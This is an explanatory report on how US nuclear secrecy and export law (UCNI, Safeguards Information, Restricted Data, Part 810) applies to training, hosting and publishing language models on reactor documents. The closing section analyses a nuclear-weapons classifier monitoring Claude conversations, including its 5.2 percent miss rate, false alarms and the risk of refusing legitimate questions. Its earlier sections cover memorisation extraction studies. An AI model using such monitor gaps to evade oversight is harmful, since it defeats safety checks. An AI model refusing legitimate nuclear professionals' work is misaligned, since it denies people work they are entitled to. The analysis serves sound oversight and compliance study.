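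Most teams start with three collections. The NRC's document system, ADAMS, holds licence applications, inspection reports and letters to and from plants. The Department of Energy's repository, OSTI.GOV, holds reports from the national laboratories, and the IAEA's International Nuclear Information System covers literature from around the world. Nuclear law generally allows training on the public documents in these collections, but copyright law may not. Many entries in the IAEA's library are journal articles or foreign reports whose publishers still hold the copyright, and American courts have not settled how far a developer may train on such works without permission.

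The team must also check that its copies came from public sources. The Department of Energy keeps some limited-distribution reports for government users, so a laboratory employee who downloads files through a work account can't assume that outsiders may have them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department must review anything that might contain Restricted Data before its public release. Reviewers sometimes make mistakes, as they did with the reports found on the open shelves at Los Alamos in 1979.

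A reactor vendor usually gives the NRC two versions of a sensitive report, a complete one and a public one without the trade secrets. A model trained on the public versions in ADAMS therefore misses some of the most useful numbers. A utility may have the complete version because it bought the reactor or the fuel, but its contract probably limits how it can use the report. Permission to use a report at one plant may not cover training a model that also serves other plants or outside contractors. Older contracts are unlikely to mention training, so the utility should ask the report's owner first.

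### Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

Congress created this category in 1982, out of concern that terrorists could use unclassified details of the nuclear weapons complex. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) sets five conditions, and information must meet all of them:

- It is government information, meaning that the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it.
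- It concerns atomic energy defence programmes.
- It covers the design of certain nuclear facilities, their security, or weapon details that used to be Restricted Data.
- Its release could reasonably be expected to make illegal weapons production, theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely.
- It doesn't fall under an exemption, such as the one for basic science.

The first condition excludes most private work. A utility's own reactor design can't be UCNI, and neither can a result a student derives independently. But facts the government has given a private company still count as government information, so an enrichment company that uses government technology may hold some. The weapons part of the third condition matters to anyone who collects old laboratory reports, because declassified information may still be UCNI.

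UCNI also differs from Restricted Data in having an exception for public documents. Under the Department of Energy's current rule, officials can't control a document as UCNI if anyone can find it in a public library or through an ordinary internet search. A developer may therefore train on a public report even though officials can still control as UCNI an internal laboratory report that contains the same facts.

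Routine access to UCNI requires a need to know for official duties or other government-authorised work. Employees of government contractors can qualify, as can members of organisations with a formal government agreement, such as a cooperative research agreement. A reactor company working with a national laboratory could therefore train a model on UCNI if the agreement covers that work. An independent university researcher would probably have to request limited access, which prohibits sharing the information with anyone else.

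A computer system that holds Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) must meet the government's security standard for sensitive unclassified data, but it may be connected to a network. Authorised users may copy a document only as far as their duties require, and they must mark and protect each copy. Question-and-answer pairs that repeat a UCNI report would presumably need the same treatment.

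Anyone who thinks a document may contain UCNI must send it to a trained reviewing official before finishing it, filing it or sending it outside the organisation. The rule defines a document as any physical medium that holds recorded information, which seems to include a drive with a model's weights on it. The ban on unauthorised dissemination covers negligent as well as intentional transfers, so a team that published an adapter without checking it could face a civil penalty.

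### Safeguards Information

Safeguards Information concerns the guards, alarms and other measures that protect nuclear plants and shipments from theft and sabotage. Despite its name, it has little to do with the inspections that verify nuclear material. Congress added it to the Atomic Energy Act in 1980, in section 147, mainly for commercial facilities. The government need not own or produce the information, and utilities write much of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule binds licensees, applicants and any "other person" who acquires the information, so a software company that receives a plant's security plan has to protect it too.

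The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists what the category covers. Much of it is easy to recognise, such as security plans, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, lock combinations and the arrival times of response forces. But it also includes engineering and safety analyses that reveal site-specific details, if their release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage. A team building a licensing assistant from a utility's files could easily come across such an analysis, which may look much like the safety documents around it.

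To get access to the information, people generally need an FBI criminal records check, a background check and a need to know. They may process it only on a stand-alone computer or system that is not connected to any network unauthorised people can use. Unless the computer sits in an approved locked container, it must start from a removable drive that also holds its programs, and staff must lock that drive away after use. This is practical for a desktop computer but awkward for a rack of graphics processors. The NRC can approve other arrangements, which a team fine-tuning a large model would probably need to request.

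Before the machine goes back to general use, it must hold no recoverable Safeguards Information. Deleting the training files would not be enough if a model that could reproduce them were still on the machine.

### Naval propulsion information

Naval and civilian pressurised water reactors share a common origin and much of their engineering, so naval documents would be useful to a civilian team. Some might turn up in a retired engineer's files. The Navy and the Department of Energy control this material as Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information, whether or not it is classified. Information about features unique to military reactors is presumed to be Restricted Data. Unclassified details can be Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), because the 2008 rule lists naval propulsion reactors among the facilities it covers. Export rules for military technology may also apply. A civilian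 project without a Navy contract has no ordinary way to get permission, so it should leave these documents out and ask the responsible government office what to do with any it finds.

### How much a model remembers

If models kept only general lessons from their training documents, these rules would matter much less once training was over. But models can also memorise text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

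p = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y₅₀ | x, y₁ … y₄₉)

Here x is the opening passage and y₁ to y₅₀ are the tokens that follow it in the book. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting all 50 right. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in 1,000 attempts. By that measure, most models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and it reproduced the Harry Potter book nearly word for word from the book's first few words.

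Famous books probably appear many times in a model's training data, while an internal plant report might appear once. Fine-tuning narrows that difference because engineers usually train the model on the same small collection several times. Hwang and colleagues trained theirs on their set of reactor questions three times.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much an adapter itself can store. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704, and nobody can predict it from a knowledge of language. The number of bits that the adapter has memorised is

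m = max(0, 704 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole sequence. The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. A rank-16 adapter for one table with 4,096 rows and columns has 131,072 weights, so at that rate it could hold between 33 and 56 kilobytes, and an adapter for a large model usually changes hundreds of tables. Tan and colleagues measured this in small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained the adapters to store as much as possible. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary fine-tuning would leave behind.

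Their other experiment is more relevant to protected documents. They planted secret numbers in the training records for an ordinary task. With supervised fine-tuning, the usual method of training on correct answers, the model stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 percent in eight-digit ones. Some of the most sensitive facts about a plant, such as a lock combination or a guard force's response time, are also short numbers.

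Using an adapter instead of retraining the whole model reduces the risk. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found less memorisation with adapters in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with little or no loss of performance. Tan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from example answers. The model stored none of the planted secrets, because it rarely or never produced them and so never received a reward for them. For the same reason, this method would be poor at teaching a model the plant-specific facts an engineer wants it to learn.

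### Combined documents and access control

A model may reveal protected information by combining harmless sentences, even if it never repeats a protected one. One report might list a plant's equipment, another describe its buildings and a third discuss what happens when certain systems fail. Together they could show an attacker what to target, although none of them needs protection by itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials who release a document from the Safeguards Information category must take care that nobody can combine it with unprotected information to disclose what is still protected. A team that checks its training documents one at a time could miss such combinations, so it also needs to test the finished model with questions that draw on several documents.

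Retrieval can combine documents in the same way, but it can also check each user's permissions first. Fortune (2026) describes a group of companies that build such systems around commercial models, so that organisations can use the models without exposing their secrets. Lee, in *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, reports on a similar design from a 2026 panel of national laboratory IT specialists. The model has no direct access to the archive, and separate software passes on only the documents that each user may see. The design's main weakness is that it depends on labels. Laboratories have decades of classified files with inconsistent or missing labels, and the software can't enforce a restriction that nobody has recorded.

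After fine-tuning, access can no longer be controlled document by document, because the model can draw on everything it has learned to answer any user. The safe course is to limit its users to people who may see all of the training documents. Withdrawing a document is also harder, because the owner may have to train the model again. A team can reduce both problems by training a separate adapter for each group of documents with the same access rules and never merging the adapters. It can then restrict or delete one adapter without losing the others.

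### How to mark the weights

No federal agency appears to have published instructions for marking weights trained on controlled or classified data. The closest is a notice of 30 March 2026 from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees government secrecy. The notice prohibits agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other unapproved networks (ISOO, 2026). It also distinguishes systems that keep learning from their users from those that stay fixed, but it gives no rule for a model already trained on classified text. It is based on the executive orders for other government secrets, not on the Atomic Energy Act.

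In their advice on AI data security, the National Security Agency and its partners recommend giving a system's inputs and outputs the same classification, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Answers from a model that reads secret documents would then be secret by default, but the advice doesn't directly settle how to classify the weights. The general marking rule in the Code of Federal Regulations offers a stopgap, since it requires anyone who cannot attach a marking to classified information to give its recipients written instructions for protecting it.

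Until an agency publishes more specific guidance, the cautious approach is to treat the weights as sensitive as the most sensitive document in the training set, and to keep a list of the training documents with the model. This will overprotect some models that have learned nothing secret, but releasing a model that has learned secrets can't be undone once people have downloaded it.

### AI on classified computers

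The weapons laboratories already run AI on classified computers. On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a cloud service with Amazon for information up to Secret Restricted Data. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud authorised to process such data across the agency. It is meant to connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites, and will host its first work under the Genesis Mission. The announcement does not name the AI models that will run there.

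Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three weapons laboratories, have also trained a shared model, named Chandler. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, explains that commercial and open models have never seen much of the laboratories' data, and that retrieval is of limited use because the laboratories can't easily share the documents with one another. They therefore use federated training. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own documents and sends only the new weights to a central server. The server averages the three sets and sends the result back for another round. If each laboratory contributes the same amount of data, the new weights are

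W = (W₁ + W₂ + W₃) / 3

The project started with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and later added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. The team first practised on about two billion tokens of public scientific papers, then moved to the laboratories' own data, including a first batch of about 150 million tokens from Sandia. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pilots to Production* that the system now runs on classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and has trained models on proprietary data from all three laboratories. They don't give the classification of that data, but note that nobody outside the weapons laboratories can reproduce the classified part of the work.

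The team has published training speeds but no scores showing how much the models learned from the laboratories' data. A separate project got encouraging results with the method when it fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on public chemistry data divided among four Department of Energy supercomputers. The shared model made better predictions than any of the four models trained at a single site.

Federated training keeps each laboratory's documents on site, but the weights the laboratories exchange could still reveal secrets. The three laboratories signed a memorandum on transferring the weights, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, and are still working on how to stop the model from memorising their data. Kotevska and colleagues rely on reviews before release to manage the remaining risk, and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much information shared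 weights leak at this scale. Adding random noise during training can hide the influence of individual records, but it can also make the model worse, and it may not hide a fact that appears in hundreds of reports.

Lee reports that the 2026 panel could not say whether a model trained on several laboratories' classified data belongs to the laboratories that supplied the data, the operator of the computers or the agency that paid.

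Los Alamos also uses a closed model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three laboratories share. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. Neither account mentions training the model on that data. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that the Pentagon wanted secure facilities where AI companies could train models on classified data, after first testing the models on unclassified data.

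Anyone can download the original Llama, but a copy fine-tuned on classified documents may contain Restricted Data, so the Department of Energy must review it before any public release. A laboratory can't wait for the restriction to expire, because Restricted Data is never declassified automatically with age. Tests that found no secrets in the model would not prove that it contained none. A laboratory that wants to share its progress with civilian engineers would do better to publish the training method, once reviewers have cleared it, so that the engineers can apply it to public documents.

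## When does sharing a fine-tuned model count as exporting nuclear technology?

An American who gives a foreigner a model trained on non-public reactor or fuel designs is probably exporting nuclear technology, even if nothing in the model is classified and both people work in the same office. For 51 destinations, the sender usually only has to report the transfer afterwards. For other countries, and for enrichment or reprocessing technology anywhere, the sender needs permission first. The rule doesn't cover public technology, but it isn't clear whether that exempts a developer who publishes a model containing technology that wasn't public before.

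### What Part 810 covers

Part 810 controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the notice of the rule's last full revision. It carries out a section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids people under American jurisdiction to take part, even indirectly, in developing or producing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation. The Energy Secretary may authorise an activity after finding that it will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". Ordinary power reactors come under the rule because they make plutonium as a by-product, as the Department of Energy's *PART 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains. These are the main subjects on either side of the line:

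| Subject | Inside Part 810 | Outside Part 810 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Conversion and enrichment | Mining and milling |
| Reactors | The vessel and parts attached to it, power controls, the primary coolant system, steam generators | Turbine generators, diesel generators, switchyard equipment |
| Fuel | Fabrication of new fuel, reprocessing of used fuel | Storage and transport of used fuel, unless linked to reprocessing |
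| Other | Heavy water production | Fusion reactors, apart from some systems that separate hydrogen isotopes |

Part 810 therefore does not cover a model that helps mechanics maintain a turbine, but it does cover one that helps engineers decide where to place fuel in the core, unless all the information that model provides is public.

The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810*, which prints the 1986 and 2015 texts side by side, defines technology as assistance or technical data "required for the development, production or use" of a covered plant or of equipment specially made for it. Assistance includes instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. Technical data includes drawings, specifications and manuals in any medium. It also includes computer codes and algorithms if they could influence, even indirectly, how a plant produces special nuclear material.

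If users can extract a vendor's core designs from an adapter, the adapter is a record of technical data in an unusual format. If they can't, but it still helps them design a core, it resembles a computer code. The department has long dealt with software as nuclear technology. Its *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025), a notice that updated the country list, mentions that small companies' applications often concern computer codes.

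The word "required" narrows the definition. An adapter that has learned only the vocabulary and style of a vendor's reports contains nothing needed to build or run a reactor. But the rule has no test for when an adapter has learned more than that. A vendor will usually do best to assume that an adapter trained on controlled files contains controlled technology, and to test it for memorised designs before arguing otherwise.

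The rule, as revised in 2015, defines 36 terms but not "transfer." Sending a file abroad clearly counts. The department also counts disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which it calls a deemed export to that person's country. For example, it would treat showing controlled reactor technology to a Chinese citizen in Ohio as an export to China.

The rule doesn't count US citizens, green card holders or people with protected status such as asylum as foreign nationals. An export happens when the employer gives a foreign national controlled technology, not when it hires them, so a company can hire an engineer from an unlisted country and keep the engineer away from the model. Dual citizens are a common difficulty because the department considers every foreign citizenship and permanent residency a person holds. It advises companies to ask before relying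 on an employee's French citizenship, for example, if the employee is also a citizen of Iran.

### Which countries need permission

A general authorisation is permission the Secretary of Energy has given in advance for a class of transfers. Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify, and normally report to the Energy Department within 30 days of starting. A specific authorisation is permission for one applicant's proposal. Before granting it, the department must get the State Department's agreement, consult the NRC and the Defense and Commerce Departments, and often wait for written assurances from the foreign government. Small companies told the department that a first application took up to 40 hours of legal help.

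The main general authorisation covers the destinations listed in Appendix A of the rule. The department added the Philippines and Singapore on 24 November 2025. Thailand lost its place in 2015 because its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States had expired. A new agreement took effect in July 2025, and the Secretary approved Thailand's return on 13 April 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) announced the change in June and put the total at 51 destinations. There appear to have been no additions since.

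A cooperation agreement does not by itself put a country on the generally authorized list. China and Russia both have agreements but are not listed, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List* (2026). India is not listed either. In July 2026 the US government announced an agreement that lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, according to Lovering's *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"* (2026), but Saudi Arabia doesn't appear to have joined the list. Some entries also cover only certain activities. Chile qualifies only for activities under one IAEA document, according to the copy of the list in CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 810*.

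The IAEA is on the list. An American university that built a model for reactor inspectors could therefore send it to the agency in Vienna and report the transfer, provided the model contained no enrichment or reprocessing technology. That condition could matter in practice because safeguards work at enrichment plants is one of the agency's priorities.

Safety work in unlisted countries also has a faster route. A US utility that wanted to send an operator-training adapter to an existing, IAEA-inspected reactor in India could propose it as operational safety assistance, giving the department at least 45 days' notice. The utility would have to wait for written approval, even if the notice period passed without a reply. If the department applied the limit it sets for training in risk assessment, the utility would also have to leave out anything about designing or redesigning a plant.

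### Why enrichment and reprocessing always need permission

The general authorisation for listed destinations does not cover technology for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production, plutonium fuel fabrication, or reactors built to produce plutonium. Enrichment and reprocessing matter most because they produce material that can be used in a weapon.

A general authorisation also depends on trust in a country, but know-how can leak even from a trustworthy one. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme. A list of trusted governments would not have prevented this, although an individual review might not have either.

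The department gives special attention to "sensitive nuclear technology", which the rule defines as non-public information important to building or running an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plant. Officials judge importance partly by what the receiving country already knows and can build, so the same manual might qualify for one country and not for another. Enrichment technology needs specific authorisation whether or not it qualifies as sensitive, and approval of an enrichment project also depends on written nonproliferation assurances from the receiving government. An adapter trained on unclassified but non-public centrifuge data would have to go through this process even for a British or Japanese partner.

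### The exclusion for public information and research

Part 810 doesn't apply to publicly available information, publicly available technology or the results of fundamental research. Information is publicly available if it is "generally accessible, without restriction, to the public". NRC reports and Department of Energy handbooks on open websites clearly meet that test, but the complete version of a vendor's report, which contains trade secrets, does not. Technology is publicly available if it "is already published or has been prepared for publication", comes out of fundamental research, or is in certain patent applications.

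Part 810 doesn't cover fundamental research, which is research whose results are ordinarily published and shared. The department gives the example of a university that models a proposed reactor with a foreign-owned company and will make all the results public. Part 810 probably doesn't cover an adapter that the university produces and releases as one of those results. The exclusion no longer applies if the company may review the results before publication and remove trade secrets. Even in an open project, the exclusion covers only what the research produces, so proprietary files that the company lends to the university probably remain controlled. A research agreement for a fine-tuned model should settle at the start whether the university may publish the weights.

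The department also warns that an unpublished interpretation or analysis of public information "may be subject to Part 810". It gives this warning in reply to a company that wants to hold seminars for a foreign customer using documents from NRC databases. The company can share the documents freely, but Part 810 may cover what its experts add to them.

The 1986 rule contained a similar limit, which excluded any non-public "technical embellishment, enhancement, explanation or interpretation" from public information. The 2015 revision removed those words, so the limit now survives as guidance, which doesn't bind the department. Only the department's General Counsel, or someone the Secretary has authorised in writing, can give a binding interpretation. But the revision probably changed less than it seems, because an analysis that only one customer has seen is not generally accessible to the public.

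### What this means for a model's answers

Language models mostly explain and interpret documents, so the warning could apply widely. Suppose an American company hosts a model trained only on public NRC files, and a foreign engineer asks it how to rearrange a reactor's fuel so that the reactor runs longer between shutdowns. The answer may be an analysis that nobody has published, and a human consultant who gave the same advice would be providing assistance.

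The company has a reasonable defence if anyone can use the service, because any member of the public could get the same analysis. That defence is weaker if the engineer uploaded the plant's own data, because nobody else could then get the same answer. It is weaker still if the company sells the service privately under a confidentiality agreement, which the department regards as a possible sign that non-public technical information is being transferred. Many answers would be harmless anyway, such as an explanation of why a reactor is hard to restart soon after a shutdown, which textbooks cover.

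When a developer releases a downloadable adapter, the legal problem is the release itself, as it is with Restricted Data. It would be hard to argue that each answer the model later gives is a separate transfer by the developer, even though the Act covers indirect participation. An American user who sends an answer to a colleague abroad makes a new transfer and has to consider whether the answer is public.

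### A fuel vendor's adapter

Imagine a US company that makes fuel for power reactors. It fine-tunes an open-weight model on its non-public core designs and keeps the result as a separate adapter. Three of its engineers in the United States want to use it:

| Engineer | Position under Part 810 | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen with a green card | Not a foreign national | Nothing |
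| German citizen on a work visa | Foreign national of a listed country | Report the transfer |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Foreign national of an unlisted country | Get specific authorisation first, unless an exception applies |

The exception most likely to cover the Chinese engineer is for staff at NRC-licensed facilities. eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* requires a US employer or contract, a confidentiality agreement, NRC clearance to move around the site unescorted, and reports to the department. Congress and the NRC created those site checks to protect plants from insiders, and Part 810 reuses them. The vendor's fuel factory has an NRC licence, but a design office in another city probably does not, so an engineer who works only there would not qualify.

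The vendor might instead let the Chinese engineer use the model through a filter that blocks design data. This could work, because the export is disclosing the technology, not employing the engineer. But the filter would have to stop every controlled answer. Giving the engineer the original open model without the adapter would be simpler.

Next, the vendor sends the adapter to a Japanese company that buys its fuel. Japan is on the list, and the department's examples of generally authorised transfers include giving a Japanese company specifications for light water reactor fuel, which is used in the ordinary type of power reactor. The vendor can send the file and report the transfer, but it must first check the training data for anything on making plutonium fuel, which some Japanese reactors use. That technology needs specific authorisation even for Japan, which is another reason to train separate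 adapters for separate groups of documents.

If the vendor knows that its Japanese customer plans to pass the adapter to a partner in an unlisted country, it can't treat the transfer as one to Japan alone. The vendor may also need specific authorisation to give the adapter to employees in its own Tokyo office who are from unlisted countries.

### If the vendor publishes it

Finally, the vendor considers posting the adapter on a public website. The vendor knows that people in unlisted countries could download it immediately. The department could reasonably treat the upload as a transfer to every country, which would require specific authorisation for each one not on the list.

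The vendor's best argument relies on the words "prepared for publication". It can argue that the exclusion already applies once it has decided to release the adapter and packaged it for that purpose. The rule's history gives this argument some support. The 1986 definition required information to reach the public before it reached a foreign recipient, or at the same time, and an upload to an open website reaches both at once. The 2015 definitions don't include that condition.

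But this reading would let anyone escape Part 810 by deciding to publish. The vendor could publicly post a core design that it could not email to a single customer in an unlisted country. Commerce's export rules suggest a narrower meaning. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* shows that those rules protect work sent to co-authors, editors, reviewers and conference organisers with the aim of publishing it. "Prepared for publication" fits such a manuscript much better than a collection of trade secrets. The Act also makes authorisation depend on the Secretary's judgement, and a court might doubt that a company's decision to publish can replace that judgement.

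The department seems more likely to win this argument, at least for designs that the vendor has always kept secret. But the vendor's case is serious, particularly since requiring permission before publishing would raise the same free-speech objections as an order against a classified model. No court appears to have decided the question. The vendor can ask the General Counsel for a binding interpretation, which normally takes about 30 days, and should do so before the upload.

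Posting the adapter could break the law and also make the technology public. Once anyone can download the file, its contents are generally accessible in the ordinary sense, so a stranger who later passes it on has a good argument that Part 810 no longer applies. Restricted Data stays classified even after a leak. The vendor would still be responsible for the original upload, and wilful violations are crimes. The department wants companies to report any violation within 30 days of discovering it, and takes into account whether they did.

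By contrast, the vendor could post an adapter trained only on public NRC documents with little risk under Part 810, which excludes every document in the training set. A strict official might call the new weights an unpublished analysis until the upload, but the vendor never kept them or their sources secret, and "prepared for publication" describes them accurately. Selling the same adapter privately to a customer in India would be riskier than giving it to everyone, because a private sale is much closer to the seminar that the department warned about.

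However, "only public documents" has to be literally true. If the vendor's engineers wrote the example answers, some of their unpublished know-how probably went into them. Publishing the training set with the adapter would help the vendor show that it used only public documents, and would let others check.

### Other American export rules

Part 810 is one of several nuclear export regimes, and the Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance* lists which agency runs each. The NRC licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material under another rule, 10 CFR Part 110. The vendor needs an NRC licence to ship fuel assemblies to Japan, but not to send an adapter there. The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which are goods and technology with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. A model that has learned how to make a specialised pump or alloy could fall under Commerce's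 rules even if it contains no reactor data.

Commerce's export rules also exclude published technology, but they still control some published encryption software, which shows that Commerce can restrict published files when it wants to. Part 810 has no comparable provision to keep published nuclear computer codes under control.

The Commerce Department treats making software available for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It has generally not treated letting foreigners run software on an American server as an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. That would favour hosted models over open ones. But a nuclear model can disclose controlled technology in its answers, so keeping the weights on an American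 server would not protect the vendor if those answers contained the vendor's core designs.

In January 2025 Commerce also created a control on AI weights themselves. Category 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of the most heavily trained closed models and exempted published weights. It would not have covered the vendor's adapter, which is tiny, builds on an open model and raises concern because of the information about nuclear fuel it encodes. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

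The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs these controls, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that this removed category 4E091. According to Gayed's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), the repeal also removed, among other things, the official definition of "model weights" and a provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad. The new regulation is interim, and the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

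Part 810 never depended on 4E091, so removing 4E091 did not loosen it. The vendor's adapter needs the same reports and permissions as before, because Part 810 applies to nuclear technology sent in any form.

The November regulation's new restrictions apply to computing power instead. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that they know will provide large amounts of computing to firms based in China and certain other countries. They also need one to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Four of those five countries are on the Energy Department's list for nuclear technology, and two joined it within the past thirteen months. Commerce is concerned that chips will be diverted, while the Energy Department assesses a country's record on nuclear trade and nonproliferation, so a vendor can't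 infer from one list how the other agency will treat a customer.

### Models and suppliers abroad

Part 810 applies to people under American jurisdiction and to the foreign subsidiaries, contractors and licensees they control. The vendor therefore can't avoid it by having its French subsidiary train and post the adapter. It also applies regardless of the base model's origin, so an American engineer who trains a Chinese open-weight model such as Qwen on controlled US designs has the same obligations as one who uses Gemma.

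The rule doesn't cover a Chinese developer that trains a model on public or Chinese nuclear documents and publishes the weights. It also doesn't stop an engineer in an unlisted country from downloading an American open model and fine-tuning it on local files, because the American developer supplied only a general tool and all the nuclear technology came from elsewhere. Commerce's chip restrictions may make it harder for Chinese companies to train future models, but they don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

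For models made abroad, the closest thing to a common standard is the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of 48 governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its members include China and Russia but not India. The guidelines cover nuclear goods and technology as well as dual-use items, and call for particular restraint over enrichment and reprocessing. In 2015 the Energy Department took several of Part 810's definitions from them, including those of "technology", "development" and "production". The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government implements them through its own export law. They also exclude basic scientific research and technology in the public domain, so they would not stop a foreign developer from releasing a model trained on open literature.

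The European Union puts the guidelines into effect mainly through its 2021 dual-use regulation. Under that regulation, making controlled technology available electronically to people outside the Union is an export, which plainly fits an upload. The regulation exempts technology in the public domain, meaning technology already made available without restrictions on its further spread. A French fuel vendor wanting to post its core designs would have a weaker argument for exemption than its American competitor, because the European text has no equivalent of "prepared for publication". However, the vendor could more easily share those designs with foreign staff in its own offices, because the regulation has no general counterpart to the American deemed-export rule.

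Britain has broader restrictions on information about uranium enrichment. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lets ministers prohibit its disclosure, and they did so by regulation in 2004. The prohibition can apply to a conversation between two people in Britain as well as to an export. Like Part 810, it applies only within one country's jurisdiction.

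## Can a model keep reactor knowledge and lose weapons knowledge?

Developers can keep most of a whole field, such as nuclear physics, out of a language model. Removing weapons knowledge while keeping reactor knowledge is much harder because the two share so much physics, and no published experiment appears to have tried it. A company that hosts its own model has the easier option of leaving the knowledge in and watching for conversations about weapons.

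### The classifier on Claude

Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure setting testing Claude models for dangerous answers. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email.

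Testing the classifier was difficult because NNSA and Anthropic couldn't share the agency's secrets or users' conversations with each other, so they used artificial prompts. Starting from NNSA's examples, Anthropic generated hundreds of concerning and harmless prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. In August 2025 it announced that the classifier had caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the other 5.2 percent of weapons prompts passed as benign.

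By then the classifier was already running on part of Claude's traffic, and it made mistakes there that the test had not revealed. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, provided enough context to identify these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well on real traffic but gives no error rates. The share of harmful conversations it misses would be hard to measure anyway, because they are left unflagged among the harmless ones.

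### What zero false alarms can show

Anthropic takes the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate teaching, medical or research discussions. The test was too small to show that. If h is the share of test prompts that concerned weapons, the published figures give

0.962 = 0.948h + (1 − h)

so h is about 0.73, and only about 27 percent of the prompts were harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. With 300 prompts, roughly 220 would have concerned weapons and 80 would have been harmless.

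If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of 80 is (1 − f)⁸⁰. That chance is 5 percent when f is about 3.7 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the test can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as about 3.7 percent.

Such a rate would matter because few people who talk to Claude about nuclear subjects want a weapon. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier would then flag:

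| False alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | 3,696 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The true rate may be far below 3.7 percent. But to show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Those prompts would also have to resemble what nuclear professionals ask. A question about training reactor operators is easy to label, but an enrichment engineer or a safeguards inspector may have to ask how someone could misuse a plant, which is harder to label. A false alarm would be a nuisance if it only led to a second review, but a serious problem if it made Claude refuse to answer.

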